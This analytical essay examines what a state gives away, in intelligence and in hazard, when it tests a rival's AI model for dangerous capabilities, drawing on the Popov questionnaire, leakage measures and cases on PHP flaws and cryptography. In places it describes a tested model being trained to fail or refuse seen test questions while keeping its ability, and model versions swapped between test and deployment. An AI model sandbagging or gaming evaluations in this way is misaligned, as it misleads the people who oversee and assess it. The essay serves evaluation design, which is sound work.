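# The intelligence and hazard costs of running secret dangerous-capability tests on a rival state's AI

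## How a state can test a rival's AI, and what the rival sees

In a dangerous-capability test, an evaluator gives an AI model a task that would help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, and records how far the model gets. Companies run these tests on their own models before release, and independent auditors also test companies' models. A government may want to test a model owned by a rival state, or by a company under that state's laws, because a model that can do such tasks is a danger to others whatever its owner intends.

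Testing a rival's model has costs that testing one's own does not. In most arrangements, the questions must pass through machines the rival controls. The rival may learn from the questions what the testing state fears, knows and can do, and the advantage it gains is the *intelligence cost* of the test. The questions or their answers may also contain technical knowledge that somebody could misuse. The *hazard cost* is the expected harm from that knowledge reaching someone who can use it. This cost depends on *marginal uplift*, which is what the recipient can do with the content that it could not do before. A state with a long-running weapons programme may get no uplift from a question that would help an amateur a good deal.

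Hardly anyone has written about this problem. The closest literature is about companies and their outside auditors, or about verifying that states keep AI agreements. Applying it to two governments that distrust each other takes a fair amount of inference.

### The parts of a probe

A *probe* is a single test item. The *verifier* is the state, or the body acting for it, that writes the probes and wants the evidence. The *tested state* is the rival whose model has to answer them. What a test reveals depends heavily on which part of a probe becomes known, so this section divides a probe into parts. The division below is an inference from how such tests generally run, and others might divide a probe differently.

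Suppose the verifier wants to know whether a model can break into a small office network. The question is the text that sets the task, which is to retrieve a particular file from the network. The test environment is a mock network of a few simulated machines, which the verifier has built with a weakness for the model to find. Many probes, such as a written question about a laboratory procedure, have no test environment.

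The *answer key* holds the correct answers or scoring rules that the verifier uses to grade the model. For the office network, it can be just a short string of characters in the target file, which the model could report only if it had got in. For an open-ended written question, the key may be pages of expert notes on what a good answer contains, and it can easily be more sensitive than the question. A verifier worried about later accusations of cheating can publish a *commitment* to the key beforehand, a cryptographic fingerprint that lets it prove later that nobody changed the key.

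*Elicitation* covers the prompting, tools or extra training that the verifier uses to draw out the most a model can do. A model that fails when asked once in plain words may succeed with a command line, fifty attempts and some training on similar tasks. It may also refuse, which is evidence about its safeguards rather than its abilities.

The verifier gets back the response, in this case a transcript of every command the model tried. It checks the transcript against the answer key to get a score, such as success in 6 attempts out of 20. Then it compares the score with a pass mark, the level at which it would treat the model as dangerous. The verifier never has to disclose the pass mark and has good reason to keep it secret, because a rival who knew it could aim to score just below it.

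Some verifiers will be able to use a *proxy task*, a harmless task that needs the same skills as the dangerous one. Where no good proxy exists, the verifier has to ask something close to what it wants to know, and secrecy starts to matter. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give two reasons for keeping test data away from a model's owner. The owner can train the model on the questions, after which the test no longer measures what the model can do with unfamiliar problems. And in a field such as cybersecurity, the test set may itself contain harmful information, with serious consequences for national security if it leaks. Their concern is mostly with companies, which would train on a test to raise their scores. A tested state would want a lower score, and it could teach its model to fail or refuse exactly the questions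 it has seen while leaving the underlying ability in place. The testing state also has to consider the intelligence cost, which mostly doesn't concern a commercial auditor.

### Four ways to reach the model

*Exposure* means the parts of a probe that the tested state can see, record or infer. It depends heavily on how the verifier accesses the model. The entries below on open-weight models and inspectors are inferences, while the other two draw partly on published work.

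| Form of access | What the tested state sees | What it can infer | What stays with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the verifier's own machines | Nothing | Nothing, until the verifier publishes a result | The whole probe |
| Closed model behind its owner's interface | Questions, prompts and tool output in plain text; responses; number and timing of queries | Much of the environment, the likely answers, a rough score | Answer key and pass mark as written documents |
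| Inspectors on the rival's premises | Everything that runs on the host's machines; the inspectors, their equipment and their conduct | The same, plus which results hold the inspectors' attention | Answer key and pass mark, if nobody brings them into the building |
| Protected shared machine | The agreed test code, the length of the run, the agreed result | The general kind of test | Questions and answer key, if the hardware holds |

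An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download and run themselves. The verifier downloads it once, like any other user, and can then run the whole test inside its own borders. It can train away the model's refusals, try every elicitation method it knows and repeat each question ten thousand times without anyone noticing. Of all the kinds of test, this one gives away the least intelligence and creates the least hazard, by a wide margin. But the rival decides which models to publish, and finding no dangerous capabilities in a published model is weak evidence that an unpublished one lacks them.

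The owner of a closed model keeps it on its own servers and rents out access through an interface. Encryption protects a question in transit, but the servers ordinarily have to decrypt it before the model can process it, so the owner gets the question in plain text and can keep a copy indefinitely. Bucknall and colleagues say that test data is especially hard to protect under this arrangement, and that this is why the evaluators behind ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one.

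The tested state can learn more than the test questions. In the office-network probe, the verifier can keep the mock network on its own computers, but the model issues a command, reads the network's reply and then issues another. All of that text passes through the owner's servers, and an engineer who read the log afterwards could rebuild a good part of the environment. The answer key is never transmitted, but a competent expert who sees the question can often work out the answer. Since the tested state also has the model's responses, it can grade them itself and get close to the verifier's score.

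Repeating a question reveals a little more to the rival. Suppose a model gets a multiple-choice question right 30 per cent of the time, and the verifier's pass mark is 20 per cent. After 20 attempts, the standard error of the measured rate, √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), is about 10 percentage points, which is too large to say with confidence whether the model is above the mark. Reducing the error to 5 points takes 84 attempts, and a question that arrives 84 times stands out in a log. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an evaluator can avoid most of this resampling if they can read the model's next-token probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text. But owners have a reason to withhold these probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of how the model is built.

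The verifier could pose as an ordinary customer. This would hide its identity, at least for a while, but the owner could still see its questions. The owner may also suspect it of distillation, which means using a model's output to train another model. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. China called the accusation groundless. An owner watching for distillation presumably looks for unfamiliar customers who send large, systematic batches of questions, and a covert capability test would look much the same.

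Neither the interface nor a disguise helps the verifier confirm that the model it tests is the one the rival actually uses. Bucknall and colleagues note that an owner could swap versions between a test and real use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists this among three main difficulties when countries evaluate each other's models, along with keeping the process secure for both parties and making the evaluation effective. Sending inspectors should help with swapping, and Scher and Thiergart are generally hopeful that physical access can substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet. But the inspections they describe in most detail involve counting chips and setting up cameras, and an inspector who counts chips brings very little worth stealing. Secret test questions would be run on the host's hardware and premises,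 probably under the host's cameras, so the exposure may be no smaller than through an interface. The host also sees which specialists the verifier sent.

The remaining option is a machine that both sides trust, built around a *secure enclave*, a hardware-protected part of a computer that runs agreed code on data its operator cannot read. Scher and Thiergart, who call this a Trusted Execution Environment, describe a set-up in which only code approved by both parties can run and neither party gains access to the other's sensitive data. In principle, this reveals only the code, the running time and whatever result the two sides agreed to release. In November 2024, they expected minimal versions soon but warned that existing AI chips might not be secure against a well-resourced state, such as the rival in this case.

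### When each side needs what the other hides

The awkwardness common to most of these arrangements has a definition. Bucknall and colleagues consider a model owner M and an evaluator E, each with a body of information, I_M and I_E, some of which they may share. Inside each lies a private set, P_M or P_E, that its holder wants to keep from the other. So nothing in P_M belongs to I_E, and nothing in P_E belongs to I_M. Each side also has a set of things it requires from the other for the evaluation to go ahead, R_M or R_E. A privacy problem exists when one side's requirements overlap the other side's private set:

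P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅, or P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

If both overlaps exist at once, the problem is mutual. (The paper's description of the first condition in words reverses the two parties, but its notation is correct.) "Information" here includes facts, knowledge of what the other party is doing and how, access to models and datasets, and assurances, for example that what one side has handed over is accurate.

Here the tested state is M and the verifier is E. The tested state's private set contains the model's weights, architecture and training methods, along with the details of its safeguards, since knowing those details would make the safeguards easier to bypass. The verifier needs assurance that it has the right version of the model. To find the upper limit of what the model can do, it also needs a version without safeguards, which owners have strong reasons to restrict. This is the first overlap between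 what the tested state wants to keep private and what the verifier needs, and most of it would also exist between a company and its auditor.

The verifier's private set contains the questions, the environment, the answer key, the elicitation method and the pass mark. Before the tested state lets a foreign government's code run on its most valuable model, it would presumably want to know that the code does not copy the weights. It would also want to know that the questions test only what the two sides agreed to test, and do not try to extract other things the model has learned, such as details of the state's military research. If the verifier announces that the model is dangerous, the tested state would want to see the questions and the answer key so that it can check the grading. All of these demands concern things the verifier wants to hide, so each state has secrets to protect from the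 other.

In these terms, exposure is any information that the verifier meant to keep in P_E but that is in I_M when the test ends, whether the tested state read it directly or inferred it.

Whether testing an open-weight model creates a mutual privacy problem depends on what the verifier means to do with the result. The owner has already released the weights, so the verifier has most of what it needs, and the test puts nothing more of the rival state's at risk. The rival can hardly ask for anything, since it may not know that a test took place. There is no mutual privacy problem if the verifier wants the evidence only for its own planning. The problem arises if the verifier wants to confront the rival with the result, because the rival will then ask to see the test questions.

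The definition is all-or-nothing, which limits its use for a government deciding whether to go ahead. A textbook chemistry question and an undisclosed software flaw are both members of P_E, so losing either one counts as the same failure. To decide, the government needs to estimate how much harm each item would do if it got out and how much the evidence is worth, which is an old trade-off in arms control.

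### Where the United States and China stand

Inspectors and shared machines both require the tested state's consent. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their work as an answer to how Washington and Beijing could check on each other. The two governments began official talks on AI in 2026, but they are nowhere near testing each other's models.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May but did not settle the matter, as Lim and Kok recount. China's commerce ministry says the first session took place during the September trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September, then produced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments'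 official statements side by side. They are nearly identical, but the White House dates the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026". The American text also uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

The incident channel is still mostly an outline. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in the middle of that month that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Even a well-staffed channel would report accidents after they happened, so it would not replace testing a model in advance to find out what it can do.

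Expectations for the November exchange included little about testing. In early October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), named three likely subjects: how to classify AI risks, what the two sides should report to each other after an incident, and how to bring more countries into the discussion. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to “exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release”, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. That would be useful, but it would fall far short of letting a rival run the tests. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the same day that there had been technical-level conversations and that he had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

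Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump opposed global rules on AI and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The AI result that Bessent presented afterwards was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, still described the separate dialogue session as set for that month. It argued that the next thing to discuss was what developers must do before they release a powerful system. No report found so far describes the session, though it may have taken place without publicity. The leaders were due to meet again in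 mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of these accounts mentions planned or ongoing joint testing. Without it, an American or Chinese verifier can test the models its rival has chosen to publish, or query models on the rival's servers, where the rival may read its questions.

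## What the choice of questions reveals about a state's fears

Good probes take experts a long time to write, so a verifier will write most of them about the dangers it takes most seriously. A rival that reads the probes can infer which dangers the verifier ranks highest and, from the gaps, which ones it overlooks. This part of the intelligence cost is the *disclosure of threat priorities*. The rival doesn't need the answer key to infer them, though the key would also reveal something about the verifier's own skill.

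If the questions show that the verifier worries most about attacks on power grids, the tested state can train its model to fail those questions, and can also move its work on such attacks to a model that no outsider can query. It may gain more from noticing a topic that the questions omit. If none of several hundred questions concerns a particular kind of weapon, the tested state has some reason to think it could work on that weapon unwatched. It could be wrong, because the verifier may cover that danger by testing published models, or may have a well-placed spy and no need to ask.

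### How harmless questions add up

A single test question rarely reveals much. For example, three questions might reach the model in the same week, about the manual for one make of industrial controller, the night shifts at a waterworks, and the time a town needs to restore its water supply after a fault. An engineer might ask any of them, but together they suggest that somebody fears an attack on a water system at night.

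American lawyers call this the mosaic theory. David Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) describes it as a basic precept of intelligence gathering that items of little or no use alone can become significant when combined. The US government mostly uses the theory to refuse requests for its records, and has done so more often since the September 2001 attacks, according to the legal website Just Security. The FBI ran a test called "Operation Mosaic" on innocuous-looking information released under the Freedom of Information Act. Its director described the test in a 1982 article, which US appeals court judge Williams recalled in a later opinion.

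Jaffer (2010) writes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement about the world, but that officials usually offer it as an argument. Pozen thinks the theory is essentially valid but complains that agencies have applied it in ways nobody could falsify. An official could use it the same way to block all testing of a rival's model, since any question might reveal something important when combined with other information.

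Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the idea to AI agreements, but there the inspected state is the one giving away information. He imagines the United States and China reporting their large training runs to each other, and warns that a series of summary reports could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments. The inspected state also has to consider what an adversary with better tools may later infer from stored data. The same should hold for a verifier's probes. If the tested state logs questions that its analysts can't interpret this year, a better AI system may sort them easily in three years.

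### The questions Germany gave Dusko Popov

During the Second World War, British intelligence controlled Germany's spies in Britain and so could read the questions their German handlers sent them. *The Double-Cross System* (Masterman, 1972) is an insider's account of what the British inferred from these questions. During the Battle of Britain, most of the questions about airfields concerned fighter bases. When British bombers went on the offensive in 1941, the questions shifted to bomber bases. Questions about food also shifted, from the location of depots, which an invading army would want to know, to rations and prices, which suggested that Germany was now relying on blockade. In August 1941 the British concluded that Germany had given up any large attack on Britain for that year.

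Masterman says the questions showed German intentions with "very fair accuracy", but he concedes this is clearer in retrospect. The August conclusion also confirmed what other evidence had suggested. By that autumn the Germans were asking both kinds of food question at once, which was much harder to interpret.

The most disputed set of questions went to Dusko Popov, a Yugoslav recruited by German military intelligence who was really working for the British. The Germans sent him to the United States in August 1941 with a questionnaire hidden in microdots, photographs shrunk to the size of a full stop. About a third of it concerned Hawaii. They wanted the positions of ammunition depots, sketches of airfields with their hangars and fuel stores, and the layout of the docks and submarine station at Pearl Harbor, which Japan attacked on 7 December.

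Masterman thought it fair to deduce that Pearl Harbor would be the first target if America entered the war, and that plans for the attack were well advanced by August. The novelist Graham Greene quoted this passage in a 1982 letter to the New York Review of Books, arguing that the intelligence services, particularly the FBI, were to blame. War History Online's *Scandal of the Century*, an account of Larry Loftis's biography of Popov, reports that 40 per cent of the questions were about Pearl Harbor and that the Germans named no other naval base.

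Accounts differ on what the Americans did with the questionnaire. According to Foy's (2018) review of Loftis's book *Into the Lion's Mouth*, no warning reached the US military, and none of the eight formal investigations of the attack mentioned Popov. Anthony Summers and Robbyn Swan, in WhoWhatWhy's *Did the FBI Drop the Ball on Pearl Harbor?*, write that the FBI did share the questionnaire with Navy and Army intelligence, where nobody treated it as significant. Historians have also argued about the affair. Bratzel and Rout published a research note on it, *Pearl Harbor, Microdots, and J. Edgar Hoover* (1982), and the same journal printed letters and replies the following year.

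The questionnaire itself, which Masterman prints in translation, makes that easier to understand. It doesn't mention Japan, a date or an attack. Summers and Swan write that it was rated urgent, but in the translation the words about urgency appear beside questions on American armoured vehicles and aircraft production, not beside those on Hawaii. The Germans also routinely asked about installations. Their questions to agents in Britain covered 288 airfields, air stations and bombing ranges.

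The Germans asked for oddly detailed information about islands in an ocean where they had almost no forces. From that, an analyst could have inferred that somebody, probably Japan, had a strong interest in Pearl Harbor. The document is too weak to support Masterman's reading that planning was already advanced. But Foy reports that the Germans were asking partly on Japan's behalf, so the questions exposed an ally's interest as well as their own. A verifier that tests for dangers its allies have raised could likewise expose those allies' concerns.

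### Measuring what the rival learns

People who argue about the questionnaire seldom say how likely an attack on Pearl Harbor should have looked before and after reading it. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer science, starts with that comparison and measures a leak by how much it improves an observer's best guess at the secret. Applying this method to probes is an inference, and the figures used here are invented to show how it works.

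Let π(x) be the probability that the rival gives to each possible secret x before the test, and let C(x, y) be the chance of seeing the probes y if the secret is x. Before the test, the rival's best guess is right with probability

V_before = max_x π(x)

After the test, averaging over everything the rival might have seen, the probability is

V_after = Σ_y max_x π(x) C(x, y)

The leakage, in bits, is log₂(V_after / V_before). *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) gives this as a standard definition of min-entropy leakage.

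Suppose the tested state knows that the verifier's greatest fear is one of four threats but has no idea which. Its guess will be right 25 per cent of the time. If reading the probes raises that to 90 per cent, the leakage is log₂(0.9 / 0.25), or about 1.85 bits. If the probes let it guess correctly every time, the leakage would be 2 bits.

Shannon entropy, the more familiar measure of uncertainty, can be high even when the rival is likely to guess correctly. Suppose the rival gives one scenario a probability of 50 per cent and spreads the rest evenly over about a million others. The Shannon entropy is 11 bits, the same as for a fair draw from 2,048 scenarios, yet the rival's first guess will be right half the time. Min-entropy leakage avoids this problem, but it depends only on the ratio between the rival's chances of guessing correctly before and after the leak. An improvement from 1 in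 1,000 to 1 in 100 counts as 3.3 bits, although the rival is still wrong 99 times out of 100, while going from even odds to certainty counts as 1 bit. A government using this measure should also look at the two chances themselves.

Some correct guesses are also more useful to the rival than others. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) accounts for this with a gain function g(w, x), the benefit to the observer of guessing w when the secret is x. The observer picks the guess with the highest expected gain, max_w Σ_x π(x) g(w, x), and the leakage is the log of the factor by which the observation raises that expected gain. The function can reward a guess that is close, that gets part of the secret, or that is right within a set number of tries.

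For example, suppose the tested state wants to know which one of four threats the verifier neglects, and each is equally likely. It has a large weapons programme in the first field and almost nothing in the other three, so a correct guess is worth 10 if the neglected threat is the first and 1 otherwise. A wrong guess is worth nothing. Before the test, its best guess is the first, with an expected gain of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. If the probes then reveal the neglected threat with certainty, the expected gain rises to (10 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 3.25, and the leakage is log₂(3.25 / 2.5), or about 0.38 bits. The unweighted measure would give the full 2 bits, because it ignores the fact that this state would have guessed the first threat anyway.

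A verifier will seldom know its rival's gains this well, but it can still bound the leakage. If no gain is negative, the leakage is at most the base-2 log of the number of possible secrets, which is 2 bits for four threats.

### How many probes give the ranking away

Suppose the verifier splits its effort 40/30/20/10 over four threats and draws each probe at random from a large stock in those proportions. The rival estimates the split by counting the probes on each threat. Its estimate of the 40 per cent share has a 95 per cent margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / n), where n is the number of probes it has seen. After 20 probes the margin is about 21 points either way, so the rival could easily mistake the threat with 40 per cent of the effort for one with 20 or 30. After 100 probes the margin is about 10 points.

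The verifier can hide its priorities with decoys, questions it sends only to mislead. If half the questions are decoys spread evenly over the four threats, the rival sees shares of 32.5, 27.5, 22.5 and 17.5 per cent. The gaps between neighbouring threats are halved, from 10 points to 5. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so the rival needs roughly four times as many to see the ranking as clearly as before.

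The table shows approximately how often the rival would identify the top threat by picking the one with the most questions. It assumes the rival knows the four shares but not which threat each belongs to.

| Probes the rival sees | Real probes among them | Rival picks the top threat | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 67% | 1.4 bits |
| 50 | 50 | 80% | 1.7 bits |
| 100 | 100 | 88% | 1.8 bits |
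| 100 | about 50 | 71% | 1.5 bits |
| 200 | about 100 | 81% | 1.7 bits |

Decoys give limited protection. Adding 100 decoys to 100 real probes lowers the rival's success only from 88 to 81 per cent. Replacing half of the 100 real probes with decoys lowers it from 88 to 71 per cent, but about half of that drop comes from sending fewer real probes, since 50 real probes with no decoys would lower it to 80. The verifier also has to choose the decoys at random, because sending exactly 25 on each threat would raise every count by 25 and leave the order unchanged.

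Decoys are better at hiding gaps. If the rival sees 100 questions and none concerns a certain threat, it can be 95 per cent confident that the threat gets less than about 3 per cent of the verifier's effort. After 20 questions, the limit would be about 14 per cent. If half the questions were decoys spread evenly across the threats, about one question in eight would concern the neglected threat.

All this makes the tests less likely to detect a danger. If the verifier can send only 100 probes, making half of them decoys cuts the real probes on its top threat from 40 to 20. Suppose the model can do 5 per cent of the dangerous tasks of that kind. The chance that it fails every real probe on that threat, and so shows no sign of the danger, rises from about 13 per cent (0.95⁴⁰) to about 36 per cent (0.95²⁰).

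A small sample of questions can miss a rare behaviour. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) planted secrets in language models and recorded the responses to all 4,096 prompts in a set. In 30 cases, at least one prompt made the model reveal its secret. An auditor who tried 256 of the prompts at random would be expected to miss every leak in 41 per cent of those cases. Feng and Stiller were looking for leaked secrets rather than dangerous skills, but a verifier searching for a rare success has the same difficulty.

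The verifier could recover some of the loss by making its decoys good enough to use as tests. They would then take as much expert time to write as any other probe, and the rival would learn of a danger from each one, which can itself be hazardous. If the decoys are written quickly, a competent analyst may recognise them as filler and leave them out of the count.

### What the rival could read in public anyway

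Much of what a verifier fears is already public. Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for, and these commonly name biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Governments give speeches about the same dangers. A rival might therefore gain little from studying probes only to learn that another state worries about biological weapons.

The rival would learn very little about which broad category of threat the state fears most. Leakage measures only how much the probes improve the rival's guess, so if public documents already let it name the top category 90 per cent of the time and the probes raise that to 95, the leakage is log₂(0.95 / 0.9), or about 0.08 bits. But the category "cyberattacks" might cover fifty scenarios, with targets from ports to payroll systems, and a government preparing for a few of them has no reason to publish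 which. If the probes raise the rival's chance of naming the most feared scenario from 1 in 50 to 1 in 2, the leakage is about 4.6 bits.

Public documents are also weaker evidence than probes of what a government believes. A company's framework concerns the company's own products, so it reveals little about what one state expects from another. An official may mention a danger in a speech to please an ally or defend a budget. Probes take up scarce experts' time and are meant to stay secret, so a rival has good reason to trust them over the speech.

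Pass marks are even more private. A published framework may describe its danger level only in words, such as giving real help to a person with basic training, and leave open how many successes on a particular test would meet it. Bucknall and colleagues argue that an evaluator may need to keep its methods and metrics private even from a model owner who cannot see the test questions, because the test may otherwise lose its value.

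The pass mark may not stay secret for long if the verifier acts on its results. The tested state knows roughly how its model scored and can see how the verifier responds. If the verifier stays silent about a model that scored 30 per cent and protests about one that scored 50, the pass mark probably lies between those scores, and the verifier's response to the next model will narrow the range. The inference is rough, since a government can have diplomatic reasons for keeping quiet about a result that alarmed it.

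A verifier can reveal less about its fears by building probes around scenarios its own government has already described publicly in detail, such as a past attack on a hospital network. The rival would learn little from those probes, but it would have had plenty of time to prepare its model.

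## What a test reveals about the verifier's own abilities

*Capability disclosure* is the part of the intelligence cost that comes from the tested state learning what the verifier knows and can do. A verifier can reveal a lot even if it asks only about dangers it has already described in public, because a hard question suggests that its author knows the subject well.

### What it takes to grade an answer

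A verifier has little reason to send a question unless it can tell a good answer from a bad one, which usually means it knows the answer or has some way to check it. Each question therefore indicates the minimum the verifier knows. For example, if the verifier asks how to get past a certain industrial safety system, and only someone who had done it could grade the answer, the tested state may conclude that someone on the verifier's side has done it.

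The hardest question in a test gives the rival a lower bound on what the verifier can grade, and with enough questions that bound gets close to the verifier's real limit. If the verifier draws n questions at random from everything it can grade, with difficulty spread evenly from zero to some maximum, the hardest will on average reach n/(n + 1) of that maximum, or about 95 per cent for 20 questions. The verifier can avoid revealing its limit by asking nothing harder than it needs to decide whether the model is dangerous. The rival can then infer something about the pass mark from the hardest question, but not how much more the verifier can do.

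When a problem is hard to solve but easy to check, a verifier's ability to grade answers doesn't show that it could solve the problem itself. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is easy, but finding the two factors from 8,633 takes some searching, and for numbers hundreds of digits long the search is vastly harder than the multiplication. A verifier can multiply two large primes and ask the model to recover them, so it knows the answer without factoring anything. It can also pose a number whose factors nobody knows and check the model's answer by multiplying the factors it returns. In both cases the verifier only needs to multiply, so the tested state doesn't learn whether the verifier can factor large numbers.

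Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, covers both kinds of question:

odds(able | probe) = odds(able) × P(probe | able) / P(probe | not able)

"Able" here means that the verifier can do the dangerous task itself. Suppose the rival starts by giving this a 20 per cent chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. If an able state is ten times as likely as any other to send the probe, the odds rise to 10 to 4, or 71 per cent. If the answer is easy to check, a state without the skill could send the question almost as readily. With a ratio of 1.2, the rival's estimate rises only to 23 per cent. (These figures are invented.)

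A verifier could also bluff by sending questions it doesn't know how to grade. An adaptive test makes this bluff hard to keep up. If a harder question follows each correct answer and an easier one follows each mistake, the tested state can see that someone is grading the answers correctly, and how quickly. It still can't be sure the expertise is the verifier's own, because the verifier may have borrowed an expert from an ally or a company.

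Easy-to-check problems have a different drawback. If the model finds a solution that nobody knew before the test, the verifier has revealed nothing about its own skill, but it has prompted a discovery that is now in the rival's logs.

### Software flaws

The simplest example of a test that reveals the verifier's abilities is one built on a software flaw that the verifier has found and nobody has fixed. To test whether a model can exploit the flaw, the verifier has to show it the software, which tells the tested state which program to examine. If the model succeeds, its transcript also contains a working attack.

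A hint that a flaw exists may be enough to find it. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, were preparing fixes for two critical flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes what happened at the security company Chainguard, as told by its chief executive, Dan Lorenc. On Friday 16 October, one of the researchers who had found the flaws told the company that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the same issue with its own tools and a leading AI model, which it had given a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. It received the full details only the next day.

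Lorenc had a motive for stressing how easy this was. He was defending his decision to publish fixed software more than six hours before the agreed release, while close to 100 vendors were still waiting. But the flaw had stayed obscure for a long time before anyone hinted at it. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers had known about it for two years.

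Others were looking too. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to use the flaws to 17 October, four days before the fixes, and InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt that early. Details then leaked a day before the planned disclosure (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*), and the maintainers brought the release forward. Lorenc and Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, disagree about whether any attack worked before the fixes came out. Lorenc says several security vendors had confirmed exploits. Adermann replied that people had only been probing and trying, and that nobody had reported a success. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry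 had overreacted.

A tested state would be better placed than Chainguard was on that Friday night. Its log would include the program's name, probably its version, and everything the model had tried. The state would also have a capable AI model, the one the verifier is testing.

A verifier reveals almost nothing about its own abilities when it tests with a flaw that already has a fix. Arghire reports mass activity against PHP servers shortly after the patches came out, so an attacker would have learned nothing new from a probe that used those flaws a month later. Such a probe would be a weaker test, though, because a model may have read a public description of the flaw during training or may look one up. The verifier can avoid this problem by writing its own program and planting a flaw in it.

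| Basis of the probe | What the rival learns about the verifier | What a success leaves in the rival's log |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched flaw the verifier knows | That it has the flaw | A working attack on software in use |
| Patched flaw | Almost nothing | An attack already public |
| Flaw planted in purpose-built software | How well it builds tests | An attack on software nobody uses |
| Open search for flaws in real software | Almost nothing | Possibly a new attack on software in use |

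Using an unpatched flaw in a test can reveal it to the rival. The rival can then repair its own systems, which ends the flaw's value for spying, and use the flaw against the verifier's country, which probably runs the same software. The verifier could protect itself by getting the flaw fixed first, but if the fix were public, the test would no longer involve an unpatched flaw. Flaws planted in a program written for the test should be good enough for most purposes, though such a program is usually smaller and tidier than a real one, and a model that can break it may still fail on real software.

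### Codebreaking

The choice of target in a codebreaking test can reveal information to the rival even if it never sees a solution. A verifier learns the most from tasks that some models can do and others can't, and it learns nothing by asking for a cipher to be broken when every model is sure to fail. A rival that sees the request may therefore infer that the verifier has reason to think the cipher is weak, and put its own mathematicians and models to work on it.

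Ciphers that nobody uses are safer targets. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is on a version of AES with fewer of the repeated rounds that scramble a message. AES is the most widely used symmetric cipher, meaning one where both sides share the same secret key. Neither attack currently affects any system in use.

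A verifier can adjust the difficulty of such a probe by changing the number of rounds, and published research shows how many rounds known attacks can break. But a verifier that asks for an attack on slightly more rounds than anyone has publicly broken may appear to have such an attack already.

The verifier can avoid that by testing every widely used cipher under the same rule. It would encrypt messages with keys it has chosen itself and ask the model to recover the keys. The list of ciphers would not reveal which one the verifier suspects, and grading would take no codebreaking skill. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) explains why this works for a complete attack like the one on the weaker version of HAWK, which runs in a few hours. The attacker can send over the code, and anyone can check that it recovers keys and signs real messages.

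But Green adds that subtler advances, which only make an attack faster, are harder to check. The verifier would most want to know about these, because they can give warning before a cipher fails completely. Computer-checkable proofs help, but an expert often still has to confirm that the theorem proved is the one intended. So a verifier that follows up intelligently on partial progress reveals that it has such experts.

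Testing every cipher alike also doesn't reduce the danger that the model succeeds in finding a weakness. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Both companies were testing their own models, so the results stayed on American machines. If an American verifier had set the same tasks to a Chinese company's model on that company's servers, it could have revealed the weaknesses to China.

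*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the US government had known for months that AI companies were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects government communications. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The news alarmed the NSA, and the Trump administration asked the companies to pause the work. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results.

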